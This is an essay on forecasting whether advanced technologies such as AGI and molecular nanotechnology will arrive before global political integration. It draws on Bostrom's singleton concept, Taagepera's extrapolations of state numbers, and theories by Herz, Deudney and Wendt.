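# Advanced technology and global political integration: forecasting which comes first

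## The question and the terms it depends on

Global political integration is the transfer of decisions and enforcement from separate states to shared institutions. People have proposed it since ancient times, and some scholars now think it inevitable. Forecasters of advanced technology rarely discuss it, yet most of their forecasts include an assumption about it. Someone forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, may assume that rival governments will race to build it or that a world body will decide who may build it and when, often without arguing for either assumption. The same is true of forecasts of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines place molecules precisely and can copy themselves. Engineers call these self-copying machines assemblers.

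The forecaster must judge whether states will still be armed rivals when they first hold a powerful new technology, or will already be bound by common institutions. Rivals have to worry about what the others will do with the technology, and a state that slows down alone may lose. Under common institutions, someone at least has the standing to set a pace for everyone. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gives avoiding arms races as one reason to want a single highest authority for the whole world, but warns that if such an authority goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

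Much of the disagreement about which comes first is about what the terms mean. In *Comparative Regional Integration* (1968), Joseph Nye wrote that theorists studying European unification had to some extent "talked past each other" because they conceived and measured integration differently. Adding a technology to the question introduces a second ambiguous term, since "arrives" is as hard to define as "integrated".

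### Sovereignty, anarchy and two kinds of integration

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means an acknowledged right to command, which is more than the power to coerce. It is supreme if nobody inside the territory ranks above its holder, and it covers everyone who lives within the borders, whatever nation they feel they belong to. Sovereignty also means that foreigners may not interfere. Some two hundred states have this status, so there is no authority above them that can enforce rules on them. This absence is called international anarchy.

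Under anarchy in this sense, no body has both the right and the means to stop a great power that breaks the rules, but there can still be order. Airlines fly across borders and states keep a great many treaties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes the "English school" of international relations, which holds that states form a society with norms and enforceable rules even though no central authority stands over them. Even Hobbes, whom the more pessimistic theorists often cite, thought leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last". Extensive international cooperation is therefore not by itself evidence that anarchy is ending.

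A state can give up sovereignty one subject at a time. Many members of the European Union are sovereign over defence but not over trade policy, currency or much of social welfare. This political integration is easily confused with economic integration, which is the growth of trade, investment and shared production between countries. Trade can grow for decades without any state giving up its power to decide anything. A German carmaker that buys Czech gearboxes contributes to economic integration, but it takes political integration for a European court to be able to overrule a German ministry on the terms under which those gearboxes cross the border.

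In *International Integration*, the political scientist Ernst Haas, Hanreider and colleagues use "integration" only for changes that end with states accepting some new central authority, and they exclude anything that rests on force. They thought common markets could start the process but did not consider it inevitable. By their definition, a conqueror who took the whole world would not have integrated it, but would still have ended the rivalry between states. A forecast is therefore hard to use unless it specifies whether conquest counts. It has to count if the question is whether armed rivals will still exist when the technology arrives, but it should not if the question is whether states will agree to unite.

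### Degrees of integration

"World government" is too loose a label to date. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) groups under it both proposals for a formal world state and proposals for a much looser "global governance". Two people could forecast those two things centuries apart and not disagree about anything. Four degrees, from lowest to highest, keep them separate:

1. A narrow agreement is a binding international arrangement that controls one technology and leaves states otherwise sovereign.
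2. A common security regime is a standing arrangement in which states, the great powers included, settle their disputes without war and treat an attack on one as an attack on all, while each keeps its sovereignty.
3. A world system of governance is a set of global institutions strong enough to settle disputes and greatly reduce rivalry between great powers, with or without a single state.
4. A world state is one political authority with a legitimate monopoly of organised force over the whole Earth.

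The narrow agreement is the easiest to recognise, because it has a text, a list of parties and a date of entry into force. A common security regime is harder to recognise, because the United Nations Charter already forbids attacks on the territory and independence of states. A forecaster who goes by signed treaties could therefore say that the world has had such a regime since 1945, while one who goes by how states behave would say it has not arrived. The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) takes the second view in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. He finds the benefits of collective security in regional cases such as NATO, but thinks the world as a whole is far from it.

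Wendt also explains that even a perfect regime of this kind would still be anarchy, because its members take part by consent. A government that changed its mind could leave and rearm, and nobody would have the right to prevent it. A fairly clean test for distinguishing common security from a world state is therefore whether a great power may lawfully leave with its weapons.

The world system of governance lies between them and is the vaguest of the four. In the philosopher Thomas Pogge's version, global bodies with courts and enforcement would have final authority over some matters, and states would keep it over others. Great-power war might become very unlikely in such a world without anything resembling a world state. Anyone who forecasts this degree needs to say in advance what would count as reaching it. One reasonable test would be whether great powers had repeatedly obeyed rulings against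 them on questions they would once have fought over.

Even the highest degree of integration, a world state, has rival definitions. Wendt follows Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. For a world state to exist, he argues, states would have to stop routinely seeing each other as physical threats and start defending one another, and an authority above them would have to make binding decisions about the use of force. He does not require a single army or leader, and he thinks that a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the international lawyer Richard Falk's minimum for a world government includes compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, a global legislature with enforcement, some centralised leadership, and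 the complete disarmament of states. A world in which one authority commanded many national armies would therefore meet Wendt's definition but not Falk's. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has had to set its own threshold.

### Where the singleton fits

"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads to everybody because people who follow it favour others who do.

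The singleton is a separate concept from the four degrees of integration, which measure how much authority states have given up to something shared. A world is a singleton if one agency has the final say, however it came to have it. Most world states would be singletons, but Bostrom excludes a government of the Earth that has independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could also exist without any integration. For example, one government or company might gain such a lead in AI that it could stop everyone else from catching up, without any state having agreed to transfer authority.

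In that case the technology would have come first and produced the singleton. So a forecast that the world will "end up" with a singleton doesn't help determine which comes first. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one, but he gives no date, and several of the routes he describes depend on the technologies whose arrival is in question.

### Degrees of technology

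A technology's arrival also has degrees. First demonstration is the first working instance, perhaps in a single laboratory or in secret. Wide industrial use begins when the technology becomes an ordinary part of production in several countries. Decisive military use begins when a state can use the technology to defeat or disarm a strong rival that lacks it.

A technology's military use can come before its industrial use. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs the next month, while nuclear power stations took roughly another decade. For a general-purpose technology such as AGI, industrial use might well come first, and the military advantage might grow out of it gradually, with no clear date of arrival. Decisive military use might also never come. If several powers acquire the technology at about the same time, none of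 them may ever be able to disarm the others.

The gap between first demonstration and the later degrees matters because it is the time diplomats have left once the technology is no longer hypothetical. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland distinguished the breakthrough from full-scale deployment for this reason in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper of the late 1990s. He thought that if assemblers came late, after much other technology had matured, the passage from breakthrough to deployment would probably be too quick to control.

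### How the answer changes with the degrees

An outcome is integration-first if the stated degree of integration arrives before the stated technology, and technology-first if the integration arrives afterward. Four degrees of integration and three of technology make twelve versions of the question, and the same history can be integration-first in some versions and technology-first in others.

Gubrud thought it highly likely that sovereign states with competing militaries would still exist as nanotechnology approached, and he wanted them to agree on arms controls before it came. An article at Nanotechnology Now likewise urges that a strategy of international regulation be ready before the technology arrives. One can consistently expect a world state to form after the technology arrives and hope for a treaty before then. Suppose, using invented dates, that a laboratory builds the first assembler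 in 2060, states conclude a treaty on assemblers in 2070, factories in many countries use them by 2080, and a world state forms in 2200. (In 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would take 100 to 200 years, with a question mark after the 200.) Judged by the treaty, the outcome is technology-first if arrival means the first demonstration, ten years before the treaty, and integration-first if it means wide industrial use, ten years after the treaty. On either measure, the world state forms more than a century after the technology arrives.

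Requiring more integration usually makes it more likely that the technology comes first, while choosing a later stage of the technology makes it more likely that integration does. The exception is the item at the bottom of the list, a treaty on the particular technology. States could build a common security regime, or even a fairly strong system of governance, without agreeing on that technology, so a forecast of general political progress cannot substitute for a forecast of the treaty.

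### Four claims that people run together

"Integration comes first" and "technology comes first" are claims only about order. Once the degrees of integration and technology are fixed, the two claims cannot both be true, but both are false if neither event ever happens.

Some arguments hold that technology causes political integration. In 1946, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Albert Einstein argued for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, because weapons and trade had shrunk the planet. Wendt, following the political theorist Daniel Deudney, adds that modern technology has increased both the cost of war and the size of territory that a single state can organise. Such arguments usually support the forecast that technology comes first, because a cause comes before its effect, though people sometimes cite them in support of integration-first. For example, if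 uniting the world requires AGI, then AGI will arrive while the world is still divided.

There are two ways around this. States may act out of fear of a technology that does not exist yet, or an older technology may unite them before a newer one arrives, as in the hope that nuclear weapons will force a political union before AGI. It helps to ask which technology is supposed to unite states and which one the forecast is about.

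The last claim is that technology makes integration impossible. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues that countries able to make everything they need by molecular manufacturing would have less incentive to stay on good terms with their neighbours. Bostrom mentions that cryptography could make singletons with strong central control harder to form. These are reasons to think union less likely, but making it impossible would take something more extreme, for instance a war that leaves no states able to unite, or a balance of forces that nobody can ever end. If technology did make integration impossible, the order would matter far more, because a world that got the technology first would have no later chance to integrate.

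Both causal claims rest on argument rather than observation when they concern technologies that nobody has built. Both can also be partly right about the same technology, which might make war more damaging while weakening the trade that gives countries a reason to avoid it.

### Median dates and hazard rates

Forecasters mostly express timing in one of two ways. One is a median date, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster whose median for a treaty is 2060 gives it a 50% chance of existing by then. The median need not be the single year they consider most likely, and it doesn't show how widely they spread the probability. They may be almost sure the treaty will come in the 2050s or 2060s, or they may spread the probability over two centuries. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date.

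A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Take a hazard of 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.99, and the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(no event after *n* years) = 0.99ⁿ

At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance that nothing has happened falls to one half after about 69 years, which is the median waiting time. After a century, that chance is still 37%. At 2% a year, the median is about 34 years. If we read Wendt's guess as even odds of a world state within 150 years, though he did not put it that way, the matching constant hazard is a little under 0.5% a year.

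Real hazards are seldom constant. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, which suggests that the yearly chance of political union is low in quiet times and jumps after a catastrophe. How a risk changes over time can matter more than its starting level. Gubrud reasoned that global war is likely "given enough time" so long as armed states confront one another. This holds if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but not if it shrinks fast enough. For example, a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to less than 2% over all future time.

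The median forecast dates of two events are not enough to establish which will happen first. Even if one event's median is fifty years earlier, the other may still happen first. The probability of that depends on how widely each forecast is spread and on whether the two events affect each other.

Once the degrees of technological advance and political integration are fixed, the forecaster has to estimate separately when each event will happen, using the history of states and treaties for integration and the progress of the technology for the other. The next step is to consider how each event would affect the other and calculate how likely each order is. The last step is to ask what the likely order implies about how soon anyone needs to act.

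## Dating a world state from the growth of states and empires

No world state has ever existed, so nobody can calculate how often one forms. But states have been getting larger and fewer for about 5,000 years, and several scholars have extended that trend to the point where only one remains. The most thorough attempt is by Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who spent decades measuring empires on historical maps. His *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) extends the trend to a single world polity around the year 4000. A "polity" is any independent political unit, from a band of hunters to an empire.

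### Counting states by their size

Taagepera needed a definition of a polity that would fit both ancient Egypt and modern Canada, and he doubted that a good one exists. He settled for counting any territory that historians give its own colour in historical atlases. He assumed that uncoloured land belonged to small groups, some no larger than a family. For the total area he used all the dry land on Earth except Antarctica, 133 million square kilometres, even for the millennia when the Americas had no contact with Eurasia. He admits that this is debatable, but argues that if treating the whole world as one system were badly wrong, his curve would fit the data badly.

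A plain count of polities would give Malta the same weight as Russia. Taagepera instead calculated the effective number of polities, which gives large units more weight. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament:

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the total area, Aᵢ is the area of each polity, and Σ means "add up". In Taagepera's example, four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land. The squares of these shares are 2,025, 841, 441 and 25, which add up to 3,332. Dividing the square of the total (100², or 10,000) by 3,332 gives 3.00, so land is about as concentrated among these four polities as it would be among three equal ones.

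Squaring the shares means that small polities barely affect the result, so the method can be used for ancient history, where historians know little about them. Taagepera tested this on a world of seven polities with shares of 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 percent, which also has an effective number of 3.00. A historian who knew only the two largest shares could still place the number between 2.82 and 3.23, however the rest of the land was split.

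The effective number measures how divided the world is, but it has the weakness of not showing whether one power could dominate the others. In the same example, three equal powers and one giant with six smaller neighbours give the same number, although the prospects for rivalry, and for one power absorbing the others, are very different.

### Extending the curve to one

Before the first states formed, Taagepera thinks, the effective number may have been as high as a million. That is a rough guess, based on groups of about ten people who each controlled some 100 square kilometres. By 1995 the number was 24. To connect the two he chose an exponential curve, which falls by the same percentage every year. It is the simplest curve available, and he knew of no theoretical reason for the percentage to change over time. The best fit, with *t* as the year AD, was:

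N = 1300·e^(−0.0019t)

On this curve the effective number falls by about 0.19% a year and halves roughly every 365 years. The r² is 0.90, which means that the curve accounts for about 90% of the variation in the data. To find the date of a world state, set N to one and solve for *t*:

1 = 1300·e^(−0.0019t)

e^(0.0019t) = 1300

t = ln(1300) / 0.0019 = 7.17 / 0.0019 ≈ 3774

Taagepera rounds this to 3800 and treats it as the date at which a single world polity would have a 50% chance of existing, since the real figures fluctuate around the curve.

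Every value in Taagepera's data lies within a factor of ten of the curve, so he drew one parallel line ten times higher and another ten times lower. The lower line is 130·e^(−0.0019t), which reaches one at ln(130)/0.0019, or about 2560. Taagepera gives this as roughly 2600. For a world state to form sooner, the world would have to depart further from the trend than it has at any time in 5,000 years, so he thought it highly unlikely that one would appear even briefly in the next six centuries. The upper line reaches one at about 4990. The fit is therefore compatible with a world state at almost any time in the roughly 2,400 years between these dates.

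A factor of ten is small compared with the fall from a million to 24, which produces the high r², but it is very large compared with the remaining fall from 24 to one, which is all the forecast covers.

Some of the early data are also doubtful. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) describes how Peter Turchin, who models the growth of empires, based part of an argument on a Median empire that reached the Indus by 600 BC. Specialists in ancient Iran question how large that empire was and whether it existed. This matters little for dating a world state, because Persia under the Achaemenid dynasty reached 5.5 million square kilometres soon afterwards. Deleting the Medes would move one jump by some decades in a series covering fifty centuries.

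### The weaker trend in population

Taagepera repeated the exercise with people in place of land. A state that held all the land would also hold all the people, so the two curves ought to reach one together. Until then the number based on population should be lower, because large states tend to form where people already live. He predicted that it would be roughly the square root of the number based on area. The fit for population was:

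N = 31·e^(−0.0008t)

This reaches one at ln(31)/0.0008, or about 4300. With slightly adjusted constants, both curves reach one in 3982, which gives his headline date of 4000.

The r² for population is only 0.68, and the data from AD 100 onwards show no trend towards a world state. Taagepera found that the effective number by population fell until about AD 100 and has been "essentially stationary" since. It was about 5 in AD 100, when Han China and Rome were both near their height, and about 5 again after 1800, but it had risen to 15 by 1995. The fitted curve gives about 29 for AD 100, which is too high, and 6 for 1995, which is too low.

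Much of this is due to China, which has been by far the most populous polity whenever its core lands were united. The territory of the present People's Republic held about 37% of humanity in 1800 and 21% in 1995. Other populations grew faster, which made the world more divided by this measure without any change in borders.

Taagepera also calculated the effective number by national product. For 1975 it was 10, compared with 14 by population and 21 by area. Nobody can extend the national product figures far into the past, but if economic weight is what allows a state to dominate others, the area figures make the modern world look more divided than it is.

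### Other projections

Taagepera compared his result with three earlier estimates. In 1967, Naroll used a study of historical empires to estimate even odds of a world state by 2200. In 1973, Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire grows exponentially and found that it would cover all land on Earth by about 3500. In 1978, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro projected that the number of independent political units would fall to one around 2300.

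Carneiro's date of 2300 is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in the number of political units. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the number peaked at around half a million in 1500 BC and had since fallen to 193. If it kept falling at the same average percentage rate, it would reach one only around the year 4350. Reaching one by 2300 would require a rate about eight times as fast. Carneiro had become more cautious by then. He called the trend towards a world state irresistible, but when an interviewer asked how long it would take, he answered "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

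In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) used a different kind of evidence, 289 archaeological cases from around the world coded for degree of political integration. They found that integration had risen over 12,000 years along a quadratic curve (one based on the square of elapsed time), and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000. They acknowledged possible problems of method and theory, and subtitled the paper "An Exercise in Archaeomancy".

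The most recent projection, in Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok's book *More People, Fewer States* (2024), combines four measures and puts a world state at about the year 4600. The chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* projects when the effective number of states would fall to one, and gets 3700 by area and 5000 by population. *How Top States Have Become Larger* projects when the largest state would hold all the world's area or population, and gets 4400 and 5300. Taagepera and Nemčok add that a world state is very unlikely much before 3000, and that "projections are not predictions".

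| Projection | What it measured | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Historical empires, assuming that some state would always be as large as the Soviet Union | Even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent political units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of polities | About 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
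| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number and share of the largest state, each by area and population | About 4600 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration in 289 archaeological cases | Probably by 5000 |

These dates span 2,800 years, although everyone was describing the same history. The later dates are not independent of each other, because Marano and Taagepera both assumed exponential change and the 2024 book continues Taagepera's series. Even so, his main date moved by six centuries between 1997 and 2024, after he and Nemčok added the measures of the largest state.

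### Population pressure as an alternative

All these projections use time as the driving variable, but the passage of time doesn't itself make states merge. The anthropologist Robert Bates Graber looked for a cause in population pressure, the ratio of people to available resources. The idea has a long history in anthropology, and Carneiro's own theory of the first states is a version of it. Carneiro argued that a village that lost a war in the Amazon basin could move and plant manioc somewhere else. In his account, the losers in the valleys of coastal Peru had nowhere to go once the good land was full, because there was desert on both sides. The winners absorbed them, and villages became chiefdoms and then states.

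The twentieth century is a difficult case for this theory because the average population of a nation increased only modestly despite rising pressure and a great deal of war. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, offered two interpretations. Pressure and war may be necessary but not sufficient for larger states, in which case any further growth will again come by force. Alternatively, political growth may have continued through voluntary federation, with nations giving up a little autonomy to the League of Nations and then the United Nations because they feared another world war. Using one observation per decade, Graber found that voluntary federation correlated strongly with population density, with an r² of about 0.75.

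That is weak evidence for the more hopeful interpretation. There were only eleven observations, and two quantities that both rise over a century will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Joining the United Nations also transfers far less authority than a world state would require, especially for a great power. Graber had already argued in *Plunging to Leviathan?* (2006) that the world could unite without a global war. Carneiro, who believed that societies never give up sovereignty voluntarily, wrote that he was a sceptic but hoped Graber was right.

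But if Graber is right about the cause, the calendar projections are doubtful, because population growth is slowing. Nemčok and Taagepera, in *World population boom and stall*, note that most projections have world population levelling off at around 11 billion by the end of this century. Pressure could still rise if resources shrank, for instance through climate change, but population growth would no longer add to it. They also describe an earlier stall, which lasted from around 250 BC to about AD 400. In AD 100 the Han, Roman and Kushan empires together governed more than half of humanity, but all three fractured within a few generations. The only long stall in their record therefore coincided with fragmentation, though one case cannot establish a rule.

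### How the extrapolations fail

Naroll's forecast failed within a quarter of a century. He had assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, and saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up. It broke up in 1991, when its area was about 22 million square kilometres. The Russian Federation kept 17 million, and no other state was as large as the Soviet Union had been. Taagepera remarks that seventy years earlier people might also have said there was no reason to expect the British empire to shrink or break up.

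*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined 168 empires and found that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 298 years. This means that an empire's risk of collapse is about 0.34% a year, regardless of its age. At that rate, an empire that existed in 1967 had a 46% chance of surviving until 2200, and Naroll also needed it to lose no territory. The dataset has oddities, such as counting Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately, but Taagepera's own figures agree on the main point. The typical large polity kept more than half its peak size for 130 years, and he found no sign that this period had lengthened over five millennia.

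The trend has reversed over the past century. Taagepera's effective number of polities by area was lowest, at 9, in 1925, when the British empire was at its largest. It had risen to 19 by 1990, and the Soviet breakup raised it to 24. According to *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, a chapter of the 2024 book, governments in Europe ruled 64% of the Earth's dry land in 1925 and now rule 21%, most of it Siberia.

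This reversal does not refute the exponential curve. The curve gives an effective number of about 34 for 1925 and 29 for 1995, so even after decolonisation the world was slightly more concentrated than the trend predicted, and the anomaly was the British peak. But the effective number nearly tripled between those dates, when the trend should have lowered it by about 12%. Because the trend takes 365 years to halve the number, political events can easily outweigh it over a few decades or even a century.

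The trend itself may also have ended. Many of the record sizes in Taagepera's data came from land where hardly anyone lived, such as the steppe for the Mongols and the Australian desert and Canadian tundra for Britain. Russia owes much of its area to almost uninhabitable polar regions. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so any new record must come, in Taagepera's words, "from someone else's hide", by conquest or voluntary merger.

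In the past, the largest states grew mainly by conquest. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* (2007), a working paper from the Institute for Research on World-Systems in California, identifies five large increases in the size of the largest states in a network that began in Mesopotamia and Egypt. In most of them, a state on the edge of an older region conquered the states at its centre. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the 2024 book, objected that it leaves out what changed after 1945, when norms of territorial integrity replaced the convention that a state may keep what it wins in war. He writes that, apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since then, and that further splits look more likely than large expansions.

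Gleditsch's point seriously weakens the extrapolation, since a curve fitted to centuries of conquest is of little use if conquest no longer enlarges states. But eighty years is short compared with earlier pauses. In the late 1100s the world's largest empire had less than half the area that Persia had reached seventeen centuries before, and Genghis Khan's conquests followed within decades. The working paper also argues that the trend has continued, partly masked by decolonisation, and cites the growing size of the leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and the rise of international organisations.

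The failure of the upward trend also does not imply a return to the fragmentation of the past. Taagepera calculated that the effective number would still be below 30 if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet regained independence, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. A return to the divisions of 1500 would require the United States, Brazil, Australia, English-speaking Canada, and the Russian and Han Chinese heartlands each to break into several pieces.

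### Message speed and the size of states

The growth in Taagepera's data is very uneven. The effective number by area was at least 8,000 before 650 BC, even when empires were at their strongest, and at most 1,300 after 500 BC, even when they collapsed. Since 1800 it has stayed below 30. Taagepera and Nemčok call the empires of the three periods Runner, Rider and Engineer empires, after the way messages travelled.

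A ruler can hold a distant province only if news of a revolt arrives in time to respond. For the first 2,400 years or so of state history, messages went on foot, and Egypt was usually the largest state. Achaemenid Persia then set up relay stations with fresh horses, which made messages much faster and led to a major increase in the area of empires (Taagepera and Nemčok, *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)*, 2024). Messages travelled no faster than horses and sails could carry them until the nineteenth century, when steamships sped them up and the telegraph made communication almost instantaneous. The British empire eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land.

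Besides fast messages, large empires needed a way to delegate without losing control, because a governor powerful enough to run a province was also powerful enough to seize it. The Persians split authority within each province. China later gave each province three specialised officials who kept watch on one another. Rulers also moved officials around frequently. Taagepera saw no real difference in technology or political organisation between the Persians and the Mongols, although the Mongol empire became more than four times as large. Communications seem to set a rough limit on a state's size, while conquest, administration and luck determine how close it gets to that limit.

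The evidence for the modern jump is weaker than for the Persian one. Taagepera was unsure whether the modern period is a separate phase, because the effective number fell no more steeply from the Mongols to the British than from the Islamic Caliphate to the Mongols. The modern jump also does not appear in the population data.

Still, if faster communication caused even some of the growth, the exponential curve already includes the effects of technology. It averages over a few inventions that arrived at irregular intervals, and extending it to 3800 assumes that comparable inventions will keep arriving at about the same average rate. Faster messages can contribute little more, since a signal can already cross the planet in a fraction of a second. Further growth would have to come from something else, perhaps better ways of supervising officials or managing very large populations. Taagepera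 conceded that nobody had yet quantified the mechanisms behind the trend, and without that there is no way to tell whether the next invention would bring the date forward by a century or a millennium.

The date of a world state and the date of a technology are not independent, so it is wrong to take 3800 from the curve, date the technology separately, and compare the two as if neither affected the other. It is also risky to start from 3800 and move the date earlier because new technology will help governments control more territory, since the curve already includes part of that effect.

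### What a forecaster can use

The projections apply only to the highest degree of integration, and only to integration that changes political borders. If the great powers accepted a world court with real enforcement, the effective number of polities would not change. Even a planet-wide European Union, which Wendt would count as a world state, might still be mapped as many separate states. The 5,000-year record of the areas of empires does not help to date a treaty on a single technology, a common security regime or a world system of governance.

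The historical record justifies a low starting probability for a world state in the territorial sense. No state has ever held much more than a quarter of the land. Taagepera's curve falls by about 17% over the next hundred years, from roughly 28 to 23, which would leave the world nearly as divided as it is now. A forecaster with no other evidence might reasonably give a world state by 2100 a 1% or 2% chance, mostly because the method could be wrong, since the curve alone implies a chance close to zero.

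The exact dates deserve much less trust. Gleditsch quotes the 2024 book's combined estimate as the year 4616, but the method gives results from 2200 to 5000 depending on what one measures, so it can't reliably identify even the century. Still, on any of these projections, a technology that arrives this century would most likely arrive in a divided world. Even Naroll's projection, which has the earliest date and the clearest error behind it, gives only even odds of a world state by 2200.

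Wendt's estimate of about two centuries is therefore far more optimistic than the record of empires justifies. To support it, he would need a cause that was weak or absent for most of the last 5,000 years and is strong now.

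## Dating a world state from theories of why states unite

A trend line shows how fast states have merged but not why, so it gives no warning when conditions change. A theory of the causes could give better forecasts. An engineer who knows a reservoir's capacity and the rate at which water flows in can work out when it will overflow, even if it never has before. To predict the date of a world state this way, a theorist would have to know what pushes states to unite, how fast that pressure is growing, and how much of it they can withstand before they unite.

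Some theorists expect trade to push states to unite, but most of those who expect union think weapons will. Weapons are at least a plausible reason for the future to differ from the last 5,000 years, because the power to destroy a whole country in a day is new. A Persian army needed months to cross an empire, but a nuclear missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, and no army can stop it at the border.

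### Herz's forecast and why he withdrew it

The political scientist John Herz is best known for describing the security dilemma, in which a state that arms out of fear frightens its neighbours into arming too, and all of them become less safe even though none meant to attack. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), Herz argued that nuclear weapons were ending the territorial state.

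According to Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005), Herz thought a state's authority over its territory rested on a "hard shell", its military ability to keep others out. He credited the philosopher Leibniz with the insight that a state too small to defend itself could not be sovereign. He argued that blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened this protection, and that nuclear weapons bypassed it. In his view, if states could no longer protect anyone, they had lost their main reason to exist.

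Eleven years later, Herz (1968) withdrew the forecast in *The Territorial State Revisited*. He now considered his earlier essay somewhat rash, and saw several signs of a "new territoriality". One was a change in weapons. In the 1950s the superpowers had kept bases and garrisons on their allies' land, so the territory of the smaller states was part of the larger ones' defences. Those bases mattered less once missiles could reach the enemy from home. Newer weapons had partly restored the territorial state that earlier ones had undermined, which is a problem for the view that the power of weapons pushes states steadily towards union.

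Herz was still not confident about the future of states, and he feared that it was almost too late for the new territoriality to develop. But he no longer expected a supranational authority to take over if it failed. Stirk reports that he now saw the alternative as "genuine, raw chaos".

Herz was right in 1957 that frontiers no longer protect anyone from a nuclear attack, but he wrongly inferred that the territorial state was finished. If a nuclear stalemate holds, a defenceless state can survive because nobody dares to attack it. Herz knew this counterargument, since his essay opens with the assurance, common at the time, that such a stalemate had ruled out major war, but he doubted it.

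*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reports that James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would undoubtedly lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that alone controlled them. Neither has happened in the 81 years since Hiroshima. That is strong evidence against the theory if nuclear weapons were supposed to unite states quickly, but almost none if they were supposed to do so slowly. If they had created a constant 5% yearly chance of union, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 0.95⁸¹, or under 2%. At 1% a year it would be 44%, and at 0.5%, which is roughly what Wendt's guess implies, it would be 67%.

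### Deudney's alternative to a world state

Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy intolerable, but he doesn't think the remedy is a world state. In his view, how large a political unit must be to provide security depends on how destructive weapons are. Gunpowder and artillery, for example, helped the stronger states of late medieval Europe expand at the expense of weaker ones. Wendt reports that Deudney compares states before the bomb to billiard balls, which survive collisions, and nuclear-age states to eggs. By this reasoning, the unit that can provide security is now the whole planet.

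Deudney thinks a world state would create a new danger by putting every weapon under one command. Jebari and Adler describe the arrangement he prefers, in which states would take weapons out of readiness, keep the means of destruction apart, and slow down the procedures for using them. Several separate authorities would have to agree before a weapon could be used, so no government, including a world government, could use one alone. For instance, one authority might hold the warheads and another the missiles. The weapons would still serve as a deterrent, but Deudney regards this arrangement as the end of anarchy because even the strongest state would depend on it for its safety.

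This falls between a narrow agreement and a world system of governance. It covers only weapons, but all the great powers would rely on it. It requires much less of states than a world state would, so it could plausibly come centuries earlier.

Deudney gives no date and claims only that integration is probable, since states do not always build what would be useful to them. The record since 1945 partly supports him, because the superpowers limited their missiles by treaty. But each kept command of its own arsenal and the right to withdraw, and the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. No great power has yet given an outside authority a veto over the use of its nuclear weapons.

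### Wendt's theory of recognition

Wendt builds on Deudney's argument but thinks that weapons alone cannot produce a world state. One obstacle is deterrence. A nuclear aggressor can't expect to survive, so states may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Another is trust. Hobbes could tell people to obey a government that already existed, because it would punish anyone who broke the social contract. States have no such government, and the first to disarm would have nobody to protect it. They might therefore never create a common authority, even if all of them would be better off under one.

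Wendt argues that states will come to see themselves differently, because people want recognition as well as safety. To recognise someone, in his sense, is to accept that they have a legitimate standing that limits what you may do to them. People sometimes die for recognition, and they would often like to receive it without returning it, but Wendt follows Hegel in thinking that one-sided recognition does not last. Those who are denied it resist, and suppressing them takes a lot of effort and resources. A master also gets little satisfaction from the esteem of a slave whose opinion he considers worthless. Only mutual recognition is stable, and people who recognise one another begin to think of themselves as "we".

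Sovereignty limits how far this can go. In war, a soldier may kill foreigners who have done nothing except belong to another state, so nobody's standing is fully secure while states keep the right to fight. Wendt sets out five stages, each of which leaves a problem that the next one solves:

1. In a system of states, every state treats the others as enemies. The strong conquer the weak, who later rebel, while equals wear each other out until they accept each other's existence.
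2. In a society of states, governments recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Better weapons make these wars more costly, and citizens become less willing to die in them.
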